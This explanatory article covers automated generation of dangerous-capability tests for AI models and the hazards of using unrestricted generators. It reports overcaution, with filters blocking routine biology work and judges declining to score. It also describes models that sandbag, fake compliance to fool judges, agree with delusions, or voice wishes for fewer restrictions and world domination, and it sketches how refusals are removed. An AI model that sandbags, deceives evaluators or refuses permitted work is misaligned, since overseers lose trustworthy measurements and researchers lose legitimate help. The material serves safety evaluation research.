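# Hazards of using unrestricted AI models to generate dangerous capability tests automatically

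## How a language model is made to write and run dangerous capability tests

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause grave harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. AI developers run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, before release. Government institutes and specialist companies run them too. Human experts wrote the early tests by hand, but researchers now increasingly use language models as well. One model writes the tasks, another attempts them, and a third marks the answers.

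Having a language model write and run the tests works fairly well for logic puzzles and short stories. It is harder for weapons, because developers train their models to refuse requests about them, and a model that refuses these requests cannot write the tests. One solution is to use a model that refuses nothing, but this creates new hazards.

### What the tests are for

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out the usual rationale for dangerous capability tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They separated tests of what a model can do from alignment evaluations, which look at whether a model tends to use its abilities for harm. They counted as extreme, for example, risks of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and the ability of a model to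 copy itself out of its developer's control.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed a strict rule of thumb: a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming somebody misuses it or it misbehaves unprompted. A test based on this rule has to find the most a model can do, so a tester learns very little from a refusal. They also wanted developers to act on bad results, which might mean delaying or pausing a training run, holding back a release, tightening security around the model, or reporting the finding to outsiders.

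Developers' reports now devote chapters to such tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and the developer used the results in rating the model's effect on all four risks as limited. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety framework to a coding model, draws its biology tests from public test sets, private tests of skills with both peaceful and harmful uses, and private tests of work that leads directly to harmful agents or to "intentional proxies" of them. A proxy is a harmless task that needs the same skill as a dangerous one.

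### Few authors, and tests that wear out

Few people can write a hard test of weapons-relevant biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a set of 70 open-ended questions that require expertise only a small number of specialists have. Answering the questions in another of its sets may require tracking down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers or knowing people in the field. People who write such questions need that knowledge too, and presumably have limited time for the work.

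A test also stops separating somewhat capable models from very capable ones once every new model passes it. Testers then call it saturated. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), a company that sells automated mock attacks claimed that its agents, with some additional training and human expertise, had overtaken every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. It called those benchmarks "totally saturated". Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* makes a similar claim about the company's own older tasks, even those it had rated as hard, though no model had yet solved its newer suite of longer scenarios. Both companies sell products meant to address this problem, so their claims alone would be weak evidence.

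Groups with less at stake have reported similar findings, however. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models succeed at apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave three computer-based biology tasks to a range of AI agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps), and every agent beat the median human expert on every task. The agents did worst on the task that needed new reasoning rather than published protocols, so they still had room to improve.

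A fixed test can also overstate danger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 60–75% of the questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but studies of a range of models found that people who used them had no significant advantage over people who had only the internet. It also warns that thresholds tied to fixed benchmarks may be obsolete within months of publication.

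Grading was automated before test writing. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models* describes a model that graded laboratory instructions written by 11 other models, the best of which were GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3. Its preliminary scores matched those of human experts who used the same rubrics, and RAND's researchers hoped automated grading could replace some slow and costly studies with human participants. Writing the tests is harder to automate. According to *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), general coding assistants do it badly because designing an evaluation takes specialised reasoning that ordinary programming does not.

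### Automated Capability Discovery

The clearest published example of a model that writes its own tests comes from *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025). It describes a discovery pipeline, an automated loop with four parts. A generator, which Lu and colleagues call the "scientist", writes probes, which are test tasks with instructions and a scoring rule. A subject attempts the probes, a judge scores the answers, and an archive stores the results, which the generator draws on for its next ideas.

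Each test is a task family, a short piece of Python code that contains two tasks, instructions for the model being tested, and a scoring rule that returns either 0 or 1. In the simplest family, the model must repeat "Hello, world!" exactly, and the code checks whether its answer matches. When a task has no single right answer, such as writing a short story, the code sends the answer to a version of GPT-4o, which judges it using the instructions and a list of criteria.

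1. The archive begins with a few trivial families. At each turn the program shows the generator one earlier family in full and short summaries of some others.
2. The generator reasons in writing and proposes a new family. The program tries it out on the subject and returns the result, and the generator has up to five rounds in which to correct mistakes or change the difficulty.
3. A second program converts the description of the family into a string of numbers and looks up the five most similar families in the archive. GPT-4o compares them and decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". If it is not, the program throws it away.
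4. The subject attempts the tasks five times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. It needs a success rate of 60% to pass.
5. The family goes into the archive with its result, as a "discovered capability" or a "failure mode".

The generator receives only a general instruction to seek surprising successes and failures. Lu and colleagues wanted the loop to find what they call "unknown unknowns", the abilities that no human test author would think to check.

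In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both generator and subject for 5,000 generations, and the novelty filter kept 1,330 families, or about a quarter. Around 20% of new proposals were still passing at the end. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as generator and the same subject, the filter kept 2,873 families, many of them odder and more interdisciplinary. The choice of generator therefore strongly affects what a tester learns about the subject.

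Lu and colleagues give the price as roughly $0.10 "per task created", which is close to the cost per generation. The whole GPT-4o run cost $450 for 5,000 generations, or about 9 cents each, but most of those were discarded. The cost per family kept was about 34 cents, which is still very little compared with a specialist's hourly fee. The human check on the output cost another $329.25.

For that check, paid online workers who had used chatbots before looked at a sample of the tasks and judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. The automatic judge's scores agreed with the workers' verdicts on the answers at an F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were right with the share of true passes it caught. The judge was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people least on the tasks they found very difficult. That weakness matters more for dangerous capabilities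 than for riddles, because developers would learn the most from the hard tasks. Online workers with two minutes per task also could not check a question in advanced virology, so the scarce experts whom the loop replaces as question writers would still be needed to check the questions.

People might also be needed to read the results. Lu and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick out the surprising ones, but the workers marked about 37% of all results as surprising. The researchers also asked the model, but its picks did not match their own, so they chose the examples by hand.

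These experiments kept to safe topics and used ordinary deployed models as both generators and test subjects. The task groups have labels such as recipe writing, legal interpretation, poetry and humour. The closest to a sensitive field are a group of 43 tasks on synthetic biology and ethical design, and some tasks on cryptography. None of the worked examples in the appendices involves a weapon or an attack. The paper's safety section therefore deals with the code that the generator writes, which runs in sealed containers without access to the internet or the host machine's files. The rest of the section describes benefits, such as allowing developers to repair a weakness in a model's guardrails if the loop happened to find one. It does not discuss what to do with a probe that is itself dangerous to read. Lu and colleagues evidently did not expect to have any, since they published their code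 and complete logs.

A discovery loop of this kind also shares a more general limit of benchmarks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks favour tasks that a tester can specify exactly, grade automatically and run cheaply in a short time, and so can both overstate and understate what a model does in real use. The loop produces thousands of such tasks, which cover more subjects without changing the form of the test.

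### Starting from a stated behaviour

Free search suits a tester who does not know what to look for. A tester with a particular worry needs something narrower. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool of that sort, which the AI company Anthropic released in December 2025. The researcher writes a "seed", a file that describes one behaviour, adds example conversations if there are any, and names the models to use. Four stages follow:

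- Understanding: a model reads the seed and writes an account of the behaviour, how it comes about and why it matters.
- Ideation: a model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, each with a simulated user and a setting.
- Rollout: a model plays the user, and any software tools in the scene, in conversation with the subject.
- Judgment: a judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a second judge writes a report on the whole set.

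The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues said a main reason for building the tool was to save researchers' time. In a few days, they produced test suites for four behaviours and ran them on 16 models. To check the method, they made ten altered models, each instructed to show an odd trait. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the unaltered versions. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but the unaltered model did so just as much.

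Bloom measures tendencies, so in Shevlane and colleagues' terms it is an alignment evaluation. The same structure would work for capability tests if a threat replaced the behaviour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes a similar method for cyber tests, in which the tester starts from a standard description of the stages of an attack and builds tasks in simulated systems to cover them. The tester then knows which parts of the threat the tests cover, which free search cannot guarantee, but the tests miss anything outside the description.

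A model that holds back while running a test can make the tested model look harmless. In Bloom, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios fixed and changed only the model that conducted the conversations, and the scores changed a great deal. For one trait, the gap between the altered and unaltered models was about one point when GPT-5 conducted the conversations and about six when other models did. Gupta and colleagues had also encountered, or at least expected, outright refusals, since they designed one feature of the pipeline partly to "prevent safety refusals" by its own agents.

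### Pipelines for cyber and biological risk

By 2026 researchers were building pipelines to generate tests in dangerous fields, most visibly cybersecurity, where public catalogues of known software flaws provide the raw material. *CVE-Factory* (2026) presents a group of agents that turn catalogue entries into working exercises in which a model must repair the flaw. It has produced more than 1,000 of these exercises, for training as well as testing. *FORGE* (2026) presents a system of five agents for attacking flaws. One agent gathers public information about a flaw, another builds a test application that contains it, and another attacks that application while a model grades each step. The system uses what it learns from one flaw when it works on the next.

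Both systems start from an already published flaw, which limits how much new danger they can create. That limit is weaker in biology. *Biorisk-gym* (2026), a project from a weekend hackathon in April 2026, is an early attempt at automated biosecurity tests that put a model under sustained adversarial pressure. *Biorisk-gym* concluded that such tests "generate highly sensitive attack protocols" and proposed releasing the tool in tiers. A hackathon project is weak evidence of how well the method works, but better evidence of how soon the problem appears, since this one ran into it within a few days.

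### Safeguards, and what happens without them

Safeguards are the measures that keep a deployed model from giving harmful help, including training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring users' accounts. They are imprecise in biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports significant refusal rates even on routine laboratory work, because refusals depend more on a request's wording than on the biology involved.

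A helpful-only model is one that its developer has trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. It is one kind of unrestricted model, which is any model without working safeguards. Other examples are a deployed model with its filters switched off and a freely downloadable model that someone has modified to stop refusing requests.

In a 2011 typology, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. His types include the data hazard, where the details themselves are dangerous (a pathogen's genome, say), and the attention hazard, where the details are already public and the danger lies in pointing to the ones that matter. An archive of dangerous probes could be both, because its tasks and answers may hold harmful details and its scores record which of many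 known ideas a given model can carry out. If the archive leaked, it could help an attacker as well as spoil the tests.

Automated Capability Discovery did not face this problem because its task families gave GPT-4o little reason to refuse. If the same loop is used to write tests about pathogens or live computer networks, an ordinary generator will tend to decline or write something bland enough to pass its own safeguards, and the archive will fill up with the wrong tasks. Developers would gain most from automatic test generation in these fields, because experts are scarcest there and missing a capability does the most harm. Testers can already avoid refusals by the model being tested. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran their main experiments on software attacks under trusted-access programmes, with safeguards disabled, to measure the limit of what the models could do.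 People had already chosen the tasks for those models, whereas a generator without safeguards would choose the tasks itself.

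## Why models with safeguards make poor writers of dangerous tests

A refusal can spoil a discovery pipeline's results when the generator writes the test, when the subject answers it, or when the judge scores the answer. If the subject refuses, the tester at least learns something about its safeguards. But the tester learns nothing about the subject if the generator refuses, because the test never runs, or if the judge refuses, because the answer gets no score.

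Refusals can come from the model's training or from the filters around it. A provider can switch off the filters for a particular tester, but the trained tendency to refuse stays in the model.

### Refusals to answer

Most of the published measurements concern the subject. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is the full study behind the results that LatchBio summarised. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks. The 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research but often contain words such as "toxin" or "pathogen". The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are invented requests that look like normal research but hide a hazard, usually in an attached data file. One Routine task asks for small proteins that would bind to a snake toxin, the sort of work used to develop antivenoms. Its Red-Team counterpart asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and a model has to inspect the attached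 sequence to find out that the protein is toxic.

Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times on each of 16 setups, where a setup is a model plus the software that lets it use tools. Of the 5,136 runs, 4,627 gave a result they could score. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every setup refused legitimate work more often than hazardous work. Setups that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (the correlation was 0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues took as evidence that refusals depend on a request's wording. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

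This is a problem for automated biology testing. A probe has to name its subject plainly enough for an expert to check it and a judge to score it, so it will tend to contain the words that trigger filters.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reports similar trouble with its own tests. In April 2026 it had a week's access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and compared them with older models. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the questions on a test of laboratory methods in molecular biology, and more than 90% of those on a test about especially worrying human pathogens. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the pathogen test. On the questions they answered, both older models scored higher than GPT-5.5. These scores are hard to interpret, because a model that answers only a tenth of a test may have answered the easiest tenth.

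How evaluators treat refusals can change how models rank. On a test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions and scored 63.2% after SecureBio corrected for refusals. Counting the refusals as wrong answers would have lowered its score to about 53%, level with the new model's.

Turning off a model's filters does not always give testers an unrestricted model. OpenAI had switched off its biology filter for SecureBio's assessment, and the new model refused almost nothing on the question-and-answer tests. But it still fully or partly refused 23% of the attempts at a task on evading DNA synthesis screening, the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. It also refused most of a series of protein-design tasks so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski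 and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in Meta's cyber tests of Llama 3.1, where models that Meta described as running "without guardrails" still refused requests.

Refusal rates vary widely by task. Liu and colleagues used the same screening task in *ABC-Bench* and worded it to hide its purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt. On their task of programming a laboratory robot, only GPT-5.4 ever refused. In cybersecurity, *PentestEval* (2025) reports only 6 refusals in 648 attempts (0.93%) to write or revise code that exploits a software flaw, and none in the earlier stages of an attack. The models that refused in *PentestEval* date from 2024 and 2025, so later ones may behave differently. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal rates on harmless requests also varied widely, from 0.26% to 40.70% across 21 models.

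Refusals by the model being tested can be useful to a tester. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report tests of a model both with and without its safeguards. Tests with the safeguards show how well they work, and tests without them show what an attacker could get by defeating them. A tester can run both kinds of test only if the probes exist and somebody can score the answers.

### Refusals to judge

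A judge reads both the probe and the answer, so it may see more hazardous text than either of the other two models. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, came up against this while building a safety dataset in English and ten African languages. They tried three commercial models as judges of how other models had responded to safe and unsafe prompts. The judges only had to classify the responses, but they often gave no verdict:

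| Judge | Unsafe prompts in English: blocked | Unsafe prompts in African languages: blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.85% | 70.83% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.16% | 36.27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Azime and colleagues retried each blocked judgment up to three times, so temporary technical faults probably do not explain the figures. They stopped using Claude Fable 5 partway through to save money, because it rejected so much. The dataset covers general harms such as political manipulation, and weapons tasks might well produce higher rejection rates. The judges differ so much that changing the judge could solve much of the problem, at least for general harms.

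Wintermute and colleagues also ran their tasks in a second form, in which the model only had to say whether it should accept or refuse the request on biosecurity grounds. In one GPT-5.5 setup, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks before the model could answer, about the same share as when they asked the model to do the tasks. The filter apparently reacted to the biology in the text, whatever the request.

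A missing score can also escape notice. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used Claude to mark the answers of small Brazilian Portuguese models on a benchmark with six safety questions. Claude refused to score two of the six, whatever the answer. The provider's system returns such refusals as normal responses, not errors, so the scoring program left out the two questions and averaged the other four. The team searched its old reports and found the same gap in all eight result files from this benchmark. Six questions are too few to estimate a rate, but the team's recommendation to record the judge's own refusals for every item is sensible and easy to follow.

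In a discovery pipeline, the damage would depend on how the program treats a missing score. If it drops the task, the archive may omit a dangerous ability. If it counts the task as a fail, the archive records that the subject cannot do something it may have just done, which would reassure a developer. Tasks with one right answer avoid the problem if ordinary code checks them, as in Lu and colleagues' pipeline, but many questions about planning or laboratory work have no single right answer.

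### Refusals to write

Researchers have published much less about generators that refuse. Azime and colleagues tried several models to write short scenarios for their dataset, and found that safety mechanisms sometimes stopped the models from writing about sensitive topics. Partly for this reason, they chose Grok 3, made by xAI. Some requests still failed, but by their published counts, refusals and quality checks together removed at most about 2% of the 2,000 prompts they aimed for in each language. They do not say how often the models they rejected refused.

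Gupta and colleagues likewise give no refusal rate for Bloom, which they built to test traits like flattery and sabotage. To guard against refusals, they passed the first stage's description of the behaviour on to the later stages. The hackathon team behind Biorisk-gym, working in a field much closer to weapons, also had trouble with models refusing.

There is also evidence that ordinary models will, when asked, write dangerous-sounding requests that they would not answer. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) used GPT-4 and Gemini, through their public interfaces, to generate prompts that a model should refuse, including requests for violence and illegal activity. The researchers gave the models examples of each type.

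But a probe needs a scoring rule as well as a question, and for a dangerous task that rule usually has to contain the correct answer, or enough of it for a judge to recognise one. Asking how to carry out a hazardous procedure reveals little, but a generator that writes the scoring rule is in effect answering the question. The rates at which models refuse to answer such questions are therefore probably a better guide to how generators would behave than the ease with which models write harmful requests.

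This is still an inference from one kind of refusal to another. A direct measurement would not be hard to design. Researchers could give several generators the same list of threats, ask for complete probes with scoring rules, and count the refusals by topic. The main expense would be paying specialists to judge whether the resulting probes tested what they were meant to.

Repeated drafting could make the losses worse. Automated Capability Discovery allows five rounds of correction, and the model could refuse in any of them. If it refused 20% of the time in each round, independently, only about a third of the tasks that needed all five rounds would survive (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The true loss could be smaller, because refusals are unlikely to be independent when the same wording tends to set off the same filter.

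### How refusals bias the archive

A generator that refuses hazardous topics more often than others produces an archive with a smaller share of tests on those topics. If it refused all topics equally often, the tester would lose some money and have a smaller archive, but the mix of topics would stay the same.

Suppose that a share h of the generator's proposals concern hazardous abilities. Refusals remove a fraction r_h of these and a fraction r_o of all the others. The hazardous share of the proposals that the pipeline keeps is then:

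h(1 − r_h) / [h(1 − r_h) + (1 − h)(1 − r_o)]

The numerator is the number of hazardous proposals that survive, and the denominator is the number of all proposals that survive. Suppose, for illustration, that h is 10%, r_h is 70% and r_o is 5%. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are hazardous, and 30 of those survive. Of the other 900, 855 survive. The hazardous share of the survivors is 30 out of 885, or 3.4%, about a third of the original 10%. A tester using this archive would undercount the dangerous abilities of every subject.

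The result depends on the gap between the two refusal rates. If the generator refused 40% of the harmless proposals instead of 5%, the hazardous share would rise to 5.3%, but the pipeline would keep only 570 tasks instead of 885. It is unclear which rates are realistic. An r_h of 70% is within the range that SecureBio reports for answering questions, and an r_o of 5% is within the range that *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports for harmless requests, but neither figure was measured on a model generating tests.

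Wintermute and colleagues also found that the filters they studied blocked ordinary biology with alarming words more often than hazards concealed in data, which complicates the split between hazardous and other proposals. A real pipeline might therefore lose much of its ordinary virology along with the dangerous kind, and keep a few tasks whose danger is not apparent from the text. It may be better to read h as the share of proposals that sound hazardous.

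The gap can widen because the generator draws new ideas from the archive. In the simplest case, each new round has the same mix of topics as the tasks that survived the last one. With the same refusal rates, the hazardous share falls from 10% to 3.4% after one round, 1.1% after two and 0.35% after three. By then, a pipeline that proposes 1,000 tasks a round would add about three hazardous ones.

Lu and colleagues' pipeline would probably not decline so fast, because its novelty filter would give a rare hazardous task a good chance of passing. The filter can't help with tasks the generator refuses to write, and the model that compares tasks for novelty could refuse too.

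Researchers can at least filter out obvious refusals. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a collection of toxic sentences that language models had rewritten without the toxicity, trained a small classifier to find and remove refusals among the rewrites. In a test archive, this would remove the refusals but not supply the missing tests. A tester would also need to log refused proposals by topic. Otherwise, the report would look much the same whether the tested model had few dangerous abilities or the generator had refused to write tests for them.

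### Milder tasks that look like the real thing

Sometimes a model neither refuses nor does what was asked. In SecureBio's protein-design tasks, the pre-release GPT-5.5 did this fairly openly. It would say that it could not help, then offer a related task with less potential for harm. Sometimes it continued with the alternative until it had solved much of the original task anyway. In one task it said it was refusing in every run and still earned some marks, so counting such statements is a poor way to measure refusals.

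If a generator wrote a test of a safer, related skill without saying so, nothing in the archive would show that the test's subject had changed.

Some models go further and fake compliance. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes tests of more than 80 models on plainly harmful requests. The researchers gave each model three options, with an example of each: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by writing something that sounds harmful but does not work. Many models often chose to pretend. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did, and the researchers could not explain why models differed so much, even within one family. This design may overstate the problem, because models might not pretend unless offered the option.

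The researchers then instructed the models to write such fakes and scored the results with eight widely used automatic judges. The fakes fooled all eight to some extent, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. A simple classifier did detect the fakes when trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Customers of a commercial provider cannot use this method because they do not have access to those activations.

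The study looked at answers, but the same habit would be especially harmful in a model that writes tests. If the model put a false answer in the scoring rule, the judge would mark a capable subject's correct answer wrong. If it gave an easy task an alarming title, most subjects would pass and the tester would overestimate the danger. The crowd workers who checked Lu and colleagues' tasks for clarity and validity would be unlikely to catch the easy task, because it can be clear and valid, and only someone who knows what the hard version looks like would notice the difference.

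Models can also shift the content of a test set even when they cooperate fully. Gupta and colleagues had several models write 100 political scenarios each. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model tested. Political slant is fairly easy for a lay reader to spot and correct, but a slightly weakened virology question is not.

### The provider's side

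Safeguards that block test writers are often working as intended. A dangerous capability test contains a hazardous problem and a way to recognise a correct solution, and an attacker would want both. The provider sees the text of the request and perhaps some account details, and an attacker can claim to be doing safety work just as a tester can. SecureBio's experts found that harmless framings could sometimes weaken GPT-5.5's refusals, and noted that intent "can, of course, be fabricated".

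In the screening task in *ABC-Bench*, for example, Liu and colleagues hid the task's purpose, as somebody with bad intentions would, but the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI recognized the purpose and refused. This was inconvenient for the researchers, but it is how those models should respond to a stranger. Even fake compliance can help a provider, because an attacker may waste a lot of time on a convincing but useless answer.

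Wintermute and colleagues doubt that there is one correct level of refusal. They think a public assistant should be stricter than a restricted platform for verified life scientists, and they note that refusals are one of several barriers, along with DNA synthesis screening, institutional oversight and the practical difficulty of making a weapon. The same reasoning supports exemptions for verified testers, which some providers already grant.

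Providers could presumably cut many needless refusals without making their models more dangerous. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no relation between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it helps with harmful ones (correlation −0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.70% of harmless requests but complied with 11.70% of harmful ones.

That would help working biologists a great deal, but not people who write dangerous tests. A better safeguard lets more harmless requests through and stops more hazardous ones, which widens the gap between r_o and r_h. If a safeguard blocked 95% of hazardous proposals and no others, their 10% share in the example would fall to about 0.6% in one round.

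## Unrestricted models: how they are made and how they misbehave

When a generator refuses requests, the obvious workaround is to use one that doesn't. Such a model can come from its developer, from someone who has altered a public model, or from a provider that has switched off its filters. How much safety training remains depends on the source.

A developer can train a helpful-only version of its model alongside the version it sells. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper about OpenAI's models, describes a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training. Outsiders can use a model like this only with the developer's permission.

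Open-weight models require no such agreement. Their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are public, so anyone with the skill and the hardware can alter a copy until it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot withdraw the copy.

Switching off a provider's filters for a trusted tester changes much less, because the model is still trained to refuse, as SecureBio found with GPT-5.5.

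### What a model keeps when its refusals go

Removing a model's refusals has very little effect on its knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) showed this with two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to measure "effective dangerous capabilities", meaning a model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The direct way would be to ask realistic dangerous questions and compare the answers with those of experts. They knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a serious security risk, so they multiplied two figures that they could measure separately:

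effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the WMDP multiple-choice test, whose questions are mild enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that a model answers, as scored by another model. Each model's accuracy is multiplied by its compliance, and the "safety gap" is the difference between the results for the released model and for the same model without its refusals.

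The refusals were removed either by further training or by editing the weights directly. The table shows the results of further training for the Llama models in biology. The capability figures are products of the published rates, and answer quality is the score another model gave to the models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

| Parameters | Accuracy as released | Effective capability as released | Effective capability, refusals removed | Answer quality as released | Answer quality, refusals removed |
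|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 70 billion | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Effective capability doubled from the smallest altered model to the largest. It stayed close to zero in the released models, except for the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more readily even before it was altered. Tests of only the released versions would not have shown this growth. The released Qwen models complied with 20% to 75% of the dangerous biology questions, so some of them hardly needed altering.

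Dombrowski and colleagues found that further training usually lowered answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, but that the drop shrank as models grew, to only 5 points for the largest Llama model. Editing the weights lowered answer quality by at most 2 points in the Llama models, though the method failed on the smallest Qwen model and the team could not make a good version of the largest Llama this way. A large model without its refusals is therefore probably almost as fluent as the original. Trivia is a crude measure, however, and a model could answer trivia questions well and still be bad at writing a hard test with a correct scoring rule.

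The capability figures are also approximate. They combine what a model knows about mild questions with its willingness to answer dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the figures will be too high if the model knows less about the dangerous questions. A model that answered a dangerous question with fluent nonsense might also count as complying, since *Strategic Dishonesty* showed that such fakes can fool automatic judges. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, adds that the small datasets used may not show everything a model can do.

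Further training on harmless material weakened the refusals too, so a company that adapts an open-weight model for its own purposes can end up with an unrestricted model by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues used an ordinary open-weight model from DeepSeek to list topics and write their dangerous questions, and a filter model removed those it classed as safe. This left 1,111 questions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They published the questions without answers because of the information hazard, so they never needed the model to write the answers, which are the more dangerous half of a probe.

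### Faults in helpful-only models

An altered model can match the original on knowledge tests and still behave differently. In 2026, researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two programs that support AI safety researchers, looked for such differences in five models. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The others were Jinx-32B, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3, and a copy of Qwen3.5 whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. The researchers did not know how most of these models were trained, so they could describe the faults but not trace them to a cause. They also did not ask the models to write capability tests, so what follows about using such models for that purpose is inference.

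Jinx-32B behaved worst. On a standard set of eight open-ended questions, it often recommended dangerous or criminal acts and expressed a wish for world domination. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The edited Qwen model and the helpful-only Sonnet 4 also showed some of it. In Sonnet 4 it was much rarer, and the model usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The researchers thought training against refusals might naturally produce this wish, and that it could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

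A generator with Jinx's habits might drift towards harms the tester never asked about. Because the generator draws new ideas from the archive, a few such probes could influence many later ones. The Sonnet 4 version of the fault would be harder to notice. The generator writes the scoring rule as well as the question, and a model that favours fewer restrictions on AI is a poor judge of what counts as a dangerous result.

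Helpful-only training does not always make a model broadly misaligned. The helpful-only GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* scored 7% on a test of misalignment, and its bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After further training on wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as versions with safety training did. In another experiment, OpenAI rewarded its model o3-mini for giving incorrect information or insecure code, and the misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version. The results therefore conflict on whether helpful-only models are easier to corrupt. A tester who trains a generator further should check it again afterwards.

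Some helpful-only models still refuse. The helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 often refused requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts, and that of Opus 4.5 sometimes did. In a discovery pipeline, such refusals would bring back the bias towards milder topics. The bias would also be harder to notice, because a tester who has obtained a helpful-only model may well stop counting refusals. If, as before, 10% of proposals are hazardous, and the generator refuses 30% of those and none of the rest, the hazardous share falls to 7.2% after one round and 3.7% after three.

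Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 also often disowned their harmful answers when a user asked about them afterwards. In Lu and colleagues' pipeline, the generator can revise its draft up to five times. A model that tends to disown such text when rereading it could weaken a dangerous probe while revising it, and the archive would contain only the weakened version.

Most of the five models agreed with users who expressed delusions. The researchers suggest that a model trained not to refuse harmful requests may also learn not to question absurd statements. If a tester gave a generator with this fault a mistaken account of a threat, it might write a polished test of something impossible. The fault would do more damage in a judge, which has to reject confident wrong answers. The judge in Automated Capability Discovery was already slightly too generous.

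The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 had a different problem, sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. In the sandbagging test, the model received a goal, simple arithmetic questions, and information suggesting that good results would interfere with the goal. The helpful-only version sandbagged much more often than the ordinary one, and in its written reasoning it put the goal ahead of accuracy. The ordinary version often recognised the set-up as a test, so its better record may not mean it is more honest. The other four helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

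Testers evaluate helpful-only models to find out the most a model can do, which doesn't work if the model sandbags. A model that sandbagged while generating tests could write easy or broken ones without refusing. It would probably do this only if it had a goal that good tests would threaten, but a pipeline's instructions could accidentally give it one, for instance by mentioning that a high score would delay a product's release.

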